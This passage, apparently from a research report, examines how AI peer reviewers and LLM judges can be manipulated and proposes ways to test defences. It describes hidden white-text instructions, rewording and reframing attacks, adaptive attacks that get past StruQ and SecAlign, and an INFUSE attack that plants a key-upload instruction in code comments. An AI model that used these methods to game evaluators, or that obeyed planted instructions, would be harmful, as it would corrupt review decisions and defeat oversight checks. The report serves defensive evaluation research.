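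Some agents have the same weakness because their actions depend on judgements. A policy might require a person to approve every change to a program. If that person relies on an AI's opinion that the change is safe, a loaded description can still get unsafe code approved.

### Training on reworded pairs

Invariance training tries to make the judgement itself more reliable. It shows an evaluator two wordings of the same text and penalises any difference in score. A simple version of the training loss is

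L = (f(x) − s)² + α(f(x) − f(x′))²

Here f is the evaluator, x is the original text, x′ is a paraphrase, s is the correct score for the original, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the flood paper deserves a 4, and the evaluator gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 6, the loss with α = 1 is 0 + 4 = 4. The first term is necessary because an evaluator could make the second term zero by giving every text the same score.

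*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on a reward model, which scores LLMs' answers and often guides their training. The paper measured how often the model gave the better of two answers the higher score, before and after changes such as paraphrases, typing errors and new formatting. In each cell below, the first figure is for standard training and the second for invariance training.

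| Type of question | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on changed text | Points lost to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 5.0, 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% | 6.6, 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% | 11.8, 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% | 4.9, 5.5 |

Training only on paraphrases also made the model more robust to other changes. But it lost accuracy on the original text in all four categories, and its robustness to paraphrasing improved clearly in only two. On safety questions it was less accurate than the standard model even on changed text, so its smaller drop in accuracy there partly reflects a lower starting point. These tests also paraphrased both answers in a pair, whereas an author trying to manipulate peer review would reword only their own paper.

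*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) used a related method on models that score how well a robot has carried out a described task. Training one of these models to give consistent scores across different wordings of the task description substantially improved both consistency and accuracy. However, the task description corresponds to the review form, not to the paper under review.

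*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes training AI judges on examples with added features that are irrelevant to quality, so that the judges learn to ignore them. Without this training, such features made Claude 3.7 Sonnet reverse 10.2% of its correct verdicts. The features also led it to correct many wrong verdicts, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

The differences an evaluator learns to ignore depend on the pairs in its training data. If the pairs differ only in synonyms, the evaluator may still respond to framing. If they include overclaims marked as equivalent to the original, it may learn to ignore differences that matter, such as whether a method works on two rivers or on any river.

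### Averaging over paraphrases

Another approach needs no training. The system writes K neutral paraphrases of a text, scores each one and takes the average:

s̄ = (1/K) Σ f(x_k)

where x_k is the k-th paraphrase. Suppose the reworded flood abstract gains 2 points, of which 0.5 comes from fortunate phrasing and 1.5 from calling the two rivers "diverse real-world conditions". Paraphrasing would probably remove the fortunate phrasing. But a faithful paraphrase would keep the frame, perhaps as "varied natural settings", so the average would stay near 5.5 instead of returning to 4. Averaging therefore suits rewording better than reframing.

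Kaneko tested a simpler version on AI reviewers. Paraphrasing an optimised abstract once more before the review removed part of the score gain. Paraphrasing up to ten randomly chosen paragraphs from the rest of the paper also reduced the gain, but by less. Perhaps the optimised abstract worked best with the exact text around it. Chance may also explain some of the reduction, since part of the original gain was probably noise.

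The robot study, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, averaged over several paraphrases of the task description, which Kaneko didn't do. This reduced errors and inconsistencies in all the models tested, but some inconsistency remained. Averaging also requires a separate query for each paraphrase.

Averaging several reviews of the same text removes only random variation. The attack by Li and colleagues still raised the average score of eight reviews. The eight scores also tended to agree more closely after the text was paraphrased or rewritten, so an editor who takes agreement as a sign of reliability might trust the inflated score more than the original one.

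A neutral paraphraser is also hard to find. Li, Wang and colleagues asked two models to emphasise favourable comparisons more. Under the standard review prompt, this raised scores by an average of 0.08 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and 0.32 when Claude Opus 4.8 did. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), two AI reviewers scored two sets of rewrites of the same paragraphs. Both preferred the same set and rated it clearer, although human readers found it harder to read. A conference that paraphrased every submission would therefore add the paraphraser's style, and the AI reviewer might mistake that style for quality.

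An attacker could also adapt. Li and colleagues mention a technique called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker tests each candidate text under many random changes and favours the texts that still do well. Against a reviewer that averages over paraphrases, an attacker using this technique would tend to choose framing that survives paraphrasing.

Attackers can also adapt when scores are corrected for known style preferences. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that chooses among eight kinds of style edit, such as changing the tone or length, and learns which ones a particular judge rewards. It raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale and evaded standard methods of controlling for style. Successful strategies didn't transfer easily between judges, so using several different models might help. But this would give only partial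 protection, since abstracts optimised by Kaneko and by Li and colleagues kept some of their advantage with other reviewers.

### Scoring evidence instead of prose

A rubric can direct an evaluator's attention to the content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) asked AI judges to score five criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair of answers in both orders. Together, these measures raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71.0%.

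A judge that agrees more with people isn't necessarily less sensitive to style. With a basic prompt, four of Soumik's five judges preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs with the same content. Two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. A judge with a rubric still receives the same formatted text. The strict prompt in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't consistently reduce the effect of framing.

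A more thorough approach would have one model read the paper and fill in a form, and another score the form without seeing the paper. For the flood paper, the form might list two rivers, the forecast error of each method and the size of the test set. If the original and the reworded copy produced identical forms, their scores could differ only by chance.

This proposal could fail in several ways. The extracting model still reads the persuasive prose, so if the form asks for a description of the test conditions, the model may copy "diverse real-world conditions" into it. An AI reviewer similarly repeated the phrase "complementary data regimes" in the attack on whole papers by Yang, Sha and colleagues. Limiting the form to names and numbers would prevent this, but the scoring model would then miss much of the paper's reasoning and its case for novelty. The form would also record false data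 unchanged, including the twelve rivers that the authors invented.

### Checking claims against data and code

Detecting false data requires evidence that doesn't depend on how the paper is worded. An AI reviewer could run the paper's code, recompute its tables from the raw data, or count the datasets behind a general claim. Recomputing the results might have exposed the accuracy figures that a rewriting model invented in Baumann and colleagues' experiment.

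The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from Thornton's code reviews and the rhinoceros photographs, where some models resisted false claims that they could check. Scientific papers are often harder to check. Authors may be unable to share their data, or may fabricate the data as well as the results. Running their code also gives attackers another way in, so the reviewer would need restrictions like those that protect agents.

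Even a perfect check could confirm only that the flood team tested two rivers. Deciding whether two are enough would still take judgement, which framing could sway.

### Leaving the decision to people

Keeping the final decision with people limits the harm an inflated score can do, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. Li and colleagues warn that a favourable AI review could sway the people deciding. AAAI's survey suggests this can happen even when the AI gives no score.

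It also matters when people enter the review process. At Agents4Science, three LLMs reviewed each submission, and papers that scored above 4.0 went on to human experts. The experts could catch a paper with an inflated score, but they could not rescue a good paper they did not see because the LLMs had underrated it, perhaps because its author wrote modestly.

AAAI's plan to withhold the AI review until reviewers have submitted their own gives better protection but saves less work, since people still have to review every paper. The plan protects the decision only if those reviews are independent of AI, which is doubtful given the widespread unofficial use of AI at ICLR and ICML.

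## How to test robustness to semantic perturbations

Researchers can test whether a defence against injected instructions also helps against subtle changes of meaning by comparing the same AI reviewer with and without the defence on several altered versions of each paper. Some alterations should leave the score unchanged, while others should raise or lower it. Researchers have run most parts of this evaluation separately, but no published study seems to combine them on a reviewer with such a defence.

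### Cross the defence with the type of edit

The experimenter makes two copies of an AI reviewer and trains one copy to resist instruction-style attacks, without showing it any other kind of attack. Both copies then review every paper in each of the versions below.

| Version | Example from the flood paper | How the score should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tests on two rivers | Sets the baseline |
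| Hidden instruction | White text telling an LLM to recommend acceptance | No change |
| Rewording | A paraphrased abstract | No change |
| Reframing | The two rivers become "diverse real-world conditions" | No change |
| Overclaiming | "The method works on any river" | No change or a fall |
| False data | Ten invented rivers | A rise, unless the reviewer can check the data |
| Damaged evidence | One of the two rivers removed | A fall |
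| Honest improvement | Ten more rivers actually tested | A rise |
| Confident, accurate prose | "The method beat the old one on both rivers" | No change |

If false data raises the score, the reviewer needs access to the team's records, but it hasn't necessarily misjudged the text.

A third copy of the reviewer, trained on the same papers and reviews but without the attacks, would help isolate the attacks' effect. SafeReview trains its model towards reviews that the model wrote for clean papers, and further training on those reviews could by itself change the model's scores.

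The experimenter also has to separate semantic edits from injected instructions. Baumann and colleagues averaged their results over four rewriting prompts, one of which told the rewriting model to jailbreak the AI reviewer. To test semantic perturbations alone, the experimenter should search the rewritten papers for instructions and exclude any that contain them.

For each type of edit k, let Δ_k(0) be the average score shift without the defence and Δ_k(D) the average shift with it. The share of the shift that the defence removes is

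R_k = 1 − Δ_k(D) / Δ_k(0)

Here is an invented example. Hidden instructions raise the undefended reviewer's scores by 1.6 points and the defended reviewer's by 0.2. Rewording raises them by 0.8 and 0.7. Then

R_instruction = 1 − 0.2/1.6 = 87.5%

R_rewording = 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 12.5%

A test with hidden instructions alone would make this defence look excellent, but an author could still gain 0.7 points by rewording the abstract.

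Even the 12.5% could be noise. Suppose the defence's effect on the rewording shift varies between papers with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average over 100 papers then has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the improvement. The experimenter would need about (2.8/0.1)² = 784 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level. The 1.4-point improvement against instructions would be clear with ten papers. A small study could therefore show that a defence works against instructions without showing whether it works against rewording.

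### Check that merit is unchanged

A reworded or reframed paper should keep the same score only if its merit hasn't changed. To check whether the merit has changed, an experimenter can ask qualified people, keep the evidence the same in both versions or run an automatic test of equivalence.

The most direct way to check that a rewrite is neutral is to have people score both versions of the paper. Each reviewer should see only one version, chosen at random, and shouldn't know that another exists. But human scores are noisy. If reviewers of the same paper differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and three people read each version, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/3), or about 1.2 points. That is far too imprecise to show that any single rewrite is neutral. Over 100 papers, the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.12, so 600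 human reviews could show that the rewrites were neutral on average, though some of them might not be.

To show robustness, the experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, say 0.3 points in either direction, and require the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy study could miss a real one. With a standard error of 0.12, the interval extends about 0.24 points either way, so the observed difference must be at most 0.06 points to pass.

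Persuasive framing can mislead human reviewers too. If they also give the reframed flood paper a higher score, the experimenter still doesn't know whether the paper improved or the framing misled everyone.

Keeping the evidence constant is easier, since a program can compare the two source files and confirm that the data, tables and equations are identical. But the prose around them can still change what the paper claims, as happened in many of the revisions that Yang and colleagues audited. Their three annotators agreed fairly well on which pairs preserved the original claims (83.3% agreement, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A follow-up could therefore compare the score gains of the 20 preserved pairs with those of the 10 others. If the preserved pairs gained as much, altered claims would be an unlikely explanation for the higher scores.

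An experimenter can test every paper for equivalence automatically, with little effort, by computing the similarity of the two texts or asking a language model whether they mean the same thing. Similarity measures don't reliably capture meaning, as the work on TextFooler showed. A language model may overlook a strengthened claim, especially if the same model wrote it, which is a risk in the check that Li and colleagues used. A different model should check the texts, and people should inspect a sample of its judgements.

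These methods work best together. The experimenter could keep the evidence in every paper constant, discard rewrites that fail the automatic test, and send a random sample of the rest to human reviewers.

### Include edits that should change the score

The test has to include edits that damage the paper, because a reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would be perfectly invariant but useless. The next table adds two more defences to the invented example. Defence A is the one described above.

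| Reviewer | Hidden instruction | Rewording | One river removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | +1.6 | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Defence A | +0.2 | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Defence B | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Defence C | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Defences B and C each remove 87.5% of the score shift caused by hidden instructions and by rewording, so those two tests can't distinguish them. When half of the paper's evidence is removed, the reviewer with defence B lowers the score almost as much as it did without the defence, while the reviewer with defence C barely lowers it.

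Dividing the response to lost evidence by the response to rewording makes the difference clearer. The ratio is 1.5/0.8 ≈ 1.9 without a defence, 14 with defence B and 2 with defence C. Defence C has only narrowed the spread of scores, so at a conference with a fixed number of places, rewording would probably move a paper about as far up the ranking as it would without a defence.

Removing an experiment also shortens the paper, so the reviewer may be reacting to the length. A control version should omit an equally long passage that matters less, such as part of the related work.

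In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) built the most careful test of this kind. They used accepted papers from machine learning and language processing conferences. A language model traced how each paper's results supported its conclusions and how those conclusions supported its main findings. It then broke one of these links and edited the text to match. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, some added a result that the experiments didn't support, and some weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed.

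For comparison, they made harmless edits to the same papers, such as switching between American and British spelling or adding small language errors. In total, they had 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions of 133 papers. If an AI reviewer notices flawed reasoning, the damaged versions should get lower scores, less praise and more comments about soundness than the harmless ones.

None of the AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the damaged versions on any of these measures. Dycke and Gurevych also divided the difference between the two effects by the normal variation after harmless edits. The most responsive reviewer reached 0.13, and DeepReviewer, which SafeReview is based on, reached 0.04. An artificial reviewer that always reported the planted flaw and lowered the score reached 1.70, so the test can detect a reviewer that catches every flaw, but it's unclear whether it could detect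 one that catches one flaw in ten.

Some planted flaws may also have been too subtle. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models included GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and models from late 2026 may do much better.

This result complicates testing defences. If the undefended reviewer doesn't react to damaged reasoning, the test can't show whether a defence makes the reviewer less sensitive to it, and defences B and C would look the same. The experimenter should first find edits that the undefended reviewer does notice, starting with severe ones such as removing a whole experiment.

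An overclaim, such as presenting a correlation as a cause, makes a paper less sound, so a good reviewer should lower its score. A defence that merely stops the score from rising solves only part of the problem.

### Check for unfair penalties

A defence could also work by discounting all confident writing. To detect this, the experimenter needs versions of the same paper that differ in tone but are equally accurate.

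Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on undefended reviewers in *When AI reviews science*. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, split equally among rejected papers, posters, spotlights and talks, and rewrote each paper's key claims in cautious, neutral and bold styles. The table shows the average change from the original score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Style | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
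|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The neutral version is a useful control because it isolates the effect of rewriting, which was very small here. Cautious versions scored lower than neutral ones, by 0.49 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.19 with GPT-5.1. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the bold versions as scoring about the same as the originals, but the drops in the bold versions' scores were statistically significant for both models. GPT-5.1 penalised bold and cautious writing about equally. If some bold versions overstated the evidence, part of that penalty was fair, so the experimenter should have people check the bold versions for accuracy.

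Running the same versions through a defended reviewer such as SafeReview would show whether the defence widens these gaps.

A similar check should test whether the AI reviewer still raises its scores for honest improvements. If a colleague fixes a muddled abstract and human reviewers raise their scores by half a point, the AI reviewer's score should rise by about the same amount. A defence that cancels this gain denies authors credit for improving their work.

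Some review systems also let authors reply to criticism. Wang, Liu and colleagues answered the AI reviewers' criticisms with confident replies that contained no new evidence, and scores rose by 0.42 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 with GPT-5.1. They did not test replies with real evidence. A full evaluation would include both kinds, because a useful reviewer should still revise its scores when the evidence warrants it.

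A filter unfairly penalises an honest paper when it raises a false alarm. Many studies summarise a filter's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) show that a filter can have a high AUC and still make many errors. On one benchmark, Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 but wrongly flagged 89% of clean texts. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC on a second benchmark but missed 69% of attacks. Both ranked texts well, but their thresholds were poorly set. An evaluation should therefore report false alarms and missed attacks at the threshold the conference would use.

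### Attack the defence that is under test

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still be weak, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Jia and colleagues retested StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had mostly measured success with one injected command. They varied the injected tasks and adapted their attacks to the defences. Both defences filter their reserved tokens out of the data, so the adapted attack replaces those tokens with the ordinary ones that the model represents most similarly.

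The table shows how well the defended Llama 3 models carried out the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the attack used gradients to optimise its text.

| Defence | Benchmark | Existing attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Seven language tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | Exam questions | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Seven language tasks | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| SecAlign | Exam questions | 0.72 | 0.88 |

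These figures come from only 50 and 25 cases, but the existing attack already succeeded much more often than in the developers' tests. Varying the commands thus mattered at least as much as adapting the attack. Adapting didn't always help, as the standard form of one hand-written attack scored 0.06 against SecAlign on the language tasks and the adapted form scored 0.04. It is safest to run both forms of an attack and report the stronger result.

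An adaptive semantic attack doesn't need gradients. The attacker runs a search like that of Kaneko or Yang and colleagues against the defended reviewer, using the reviewer's scores as feedback. If the defence paraphrases each paper before review, the search should use scores from the paraphrased versions. Reusing rewrites that worked on the undefended reviewer takes less work, but it can overstate the defence's robustness, because those rewrites may depend on tendencies in the reviewer that the training happened to change.

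The size of the search also matters. Li and colleagues took a paper whose score they hadn't been able to raise significantly and gave the attack about 17 times the usual budget. The score, which had initially risen by 0.5, rose by roughly another point. This is only one paper, so the size of the effect may not be typical. But it suggests that evaluations should plot the gain against the number of reviews the attacker used, because a defence that only doubles the cost of a one-dollar attack achieves little.

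### Score the chosen text again

Keeping the best of many wordings inflates the apparent gain, and the size of this error can be calculated. Suppose an attacker writes 20 equally good abstracts, and the measured score of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. (This is roughly what happens if single reviews vary by 0.5 and the attacker averages six of them.) The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to gain

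1.87 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37 points

This gain is purely luck, and it grows with the size of the search. With about 250 candidates, as in Kaneko's full search, the highest score would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, a false gain of 0.56 points.

The remedy is to discard the reviews used to choose the text and collect new ones for it. The new reviews' errors are independent of the selection, so the false gain averages zero. If the original paper was included because of its low score, it also needs new reviews to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

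The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much selection could have inflated the results of Yang and colleagues. Their attack averages three reviews per version and runs for up to eight rounds. The highest of eight draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. They report variation of 0.10 to 0.28 points between reviews, so the false gain would be only about 0.08 to 0.23 points.

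However, repeated reviews of one text may understate the relevant noise. The Claude reviewers in that experiment ran at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Dycke and Gurevych found that harmless edits changed reviews considerably, even though they had turned randomness off where they could. A reviewer can therefore score one text very consistently but give it a different score after a change of spelling. Reviewing several harmlessly edited versions of each original would give a better baseline than reviewing a single version several times.

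Fresh reviews from the same model remove any gain that came from luck, but keep any gain that came from quirks of the model that the attacker has found. Those quirks are a real weakness if the conference uses that model. Reviews from other models show how much of the gain would remain if the attacker didn't know which model the conference used.

A test can also vary the review form. Yang and colleagues optimised papers for the ICLR form and then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score them on three forms. Scores rose by 1.20 points on the ICLR form, 0.60 on the NeurIPS form and 0.53 on the ICML form. The ICLR scale runs from 1 to 10 and the other two from 1 to 6, so these gains cover 13%, 12% and 11% of the range. Relative to the scales, most of the effect carried over to the other two forms, even though the raw gains there were about half as large.

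### Decide what counts as a success

Studies of AI reviewers disagree about when an attack has succeeded, and the choice can change the headline figure several times over. Suppose an attack shifts the average scores of ten papers by these amounts:

−0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4

Each version has eight reviews, and individual reviews vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of each shift is then 0.8 × √(2/8) = 0.4, so a shift must exceed about 0.66 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table applies three criteria to these invented results.

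| Criterion | Success rate | Average gain among successes | Success rate if the edits did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 80% | 0.64 | About 50% |
| Significant increase | 40% | 1.00 | About 5% |
| At least one full point | 20% | 1.25 | Under 1% |

The average shift over all ten papers is 0.46. A stricter criterion for success lowers the success rate and raises the average gain among successes, so researchers could make the same attack look common or powerful by choosing which figure to emphasise.

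Li and colleagues report the first two criteria, and Yang and colleagues use the third. Their success rates of about 38% and 75% therefore measure different things, and readers can't use them to compare the attacks.

The rate of significant increases also depends on how many reviews the experimenter collects and how much individual reviews vary. With 32 reviews per version instead of eight, the threshold in the invented example would fall to 0.33 and the success rate would rise to 50%, although the shifts are the same. With eight reviews per version that varied twice as much, the threshold would rise to 1.3 and the success rate would drop to 10%. A defence that made the reviewer more erratic would therefore seem to make it more robust, and SafeReview did slightly increase the variation between runs.

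The full-point criterion depends on the scale, because one point is a ninth of the range on the ICLR form but a fifth on the ICML form. The criterion also misses smaller shifts that could move a borderline paper over the threshold.

The average shift over all papers, with its confidence interval, avoids most of these problems and should come first. A conference also needs to know how many decisions change. The experimenter can estimate this by fixing the number of accepted papers, altering only a few submissions and counting how many of those are accepted in place of unaltered ones.

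### What current benchmarks cover

The newest benchmarks for AI agents test injected instructions thoroughly but omit everything else. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 kinds of attack. One attack places an instruction to upload a private key in a program's comments. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to an LLM judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks of the computer.

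*INFUSE* has several features that a semantic benchmark could copy. It runs nearly every model on the same tasks with and without attacks, which shows whether a model resists the attack or just fails at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. They also compared their LLM judge with people and found only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53); the judge tended to miss successful attacks. Judging whether a review has become unfairly generous is probably harder, since there is no uploaded key to look for.

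Adding explicit warnings to the prompt reduced attack success in *INFUSE* from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. But every attack in the benchmark contains an instruction, so it can't be used to test how this or any other defence handles text without commands.

The peer-review robustness test in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) has the same limit. It takes 50 rejected papers and adds text after each conclusion to influence LLM reviewers. *Beyond Imitation*'s own AI reviewer detected the manipulation in 8 of the 50.

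The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is the best existing basis for testing reframing. An automatic process selects the preprints, checking two databases to exclude published papers and confirming that each source file compiles. Anyone can rerun this process on newer preprints to test later models on papers that weren't in their training data.

The benchmark uses unpublished papers, most of which have no human reviews, so it can show that a score rose after reframing, but not whether the original score was right or whether human reviewers would also have raised it. It also lacks damaged papers and honest improvements, and its developers tested only undefended reviewers.

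The next table shows which combinations of AI reviewer and edit researchers have tested. "None known" means that no published result seems to exist.

| Type of edit | Undefended AI reviewer | AI reviewer trained against commands |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Xin and colleagues, *Beyond Imitation* | Xin and colleagues |
| Rewording | Kaneko, Li and colleagues | None known |
| Reframing | Yang and colleagues; Li, Wang and colleagues | None known |
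| Overclaiming | Li and colleagues (mild), Dycke and Gurevych | None known |
| False data | *BadScientist* | None known |
| Damaged evidence | Dycke and Gurevych | None known |
| Honest improvement, checked by people | None known | None known |
| Confident, accurate prose | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Indirect check by Xin and colleagues |

The second column has more entries for other systems, because Geng, Gong, Choi and their colleagues tested defences on planted falsehoods or forged records. The largest gap is in tests of rewording and reframing.

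Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test AI reviewers against both prompt injection and automated rewriting before they influence any decision. The most useful next experiment would be to run the attack by Yang and colleagues against both DeepReviewer-14B and SafeReview, then score the final versions again with fresh reviews. This would measure how much protection against injected commands carries over to reframing. It would be fairly easy to run, because the attack has been released and needs at most 27 reviews per paper, three for the original and three in each of eight rounds. Adding papers with a key experiment removed would show whether any improvement came from better judgement or from indifference to changes in general.
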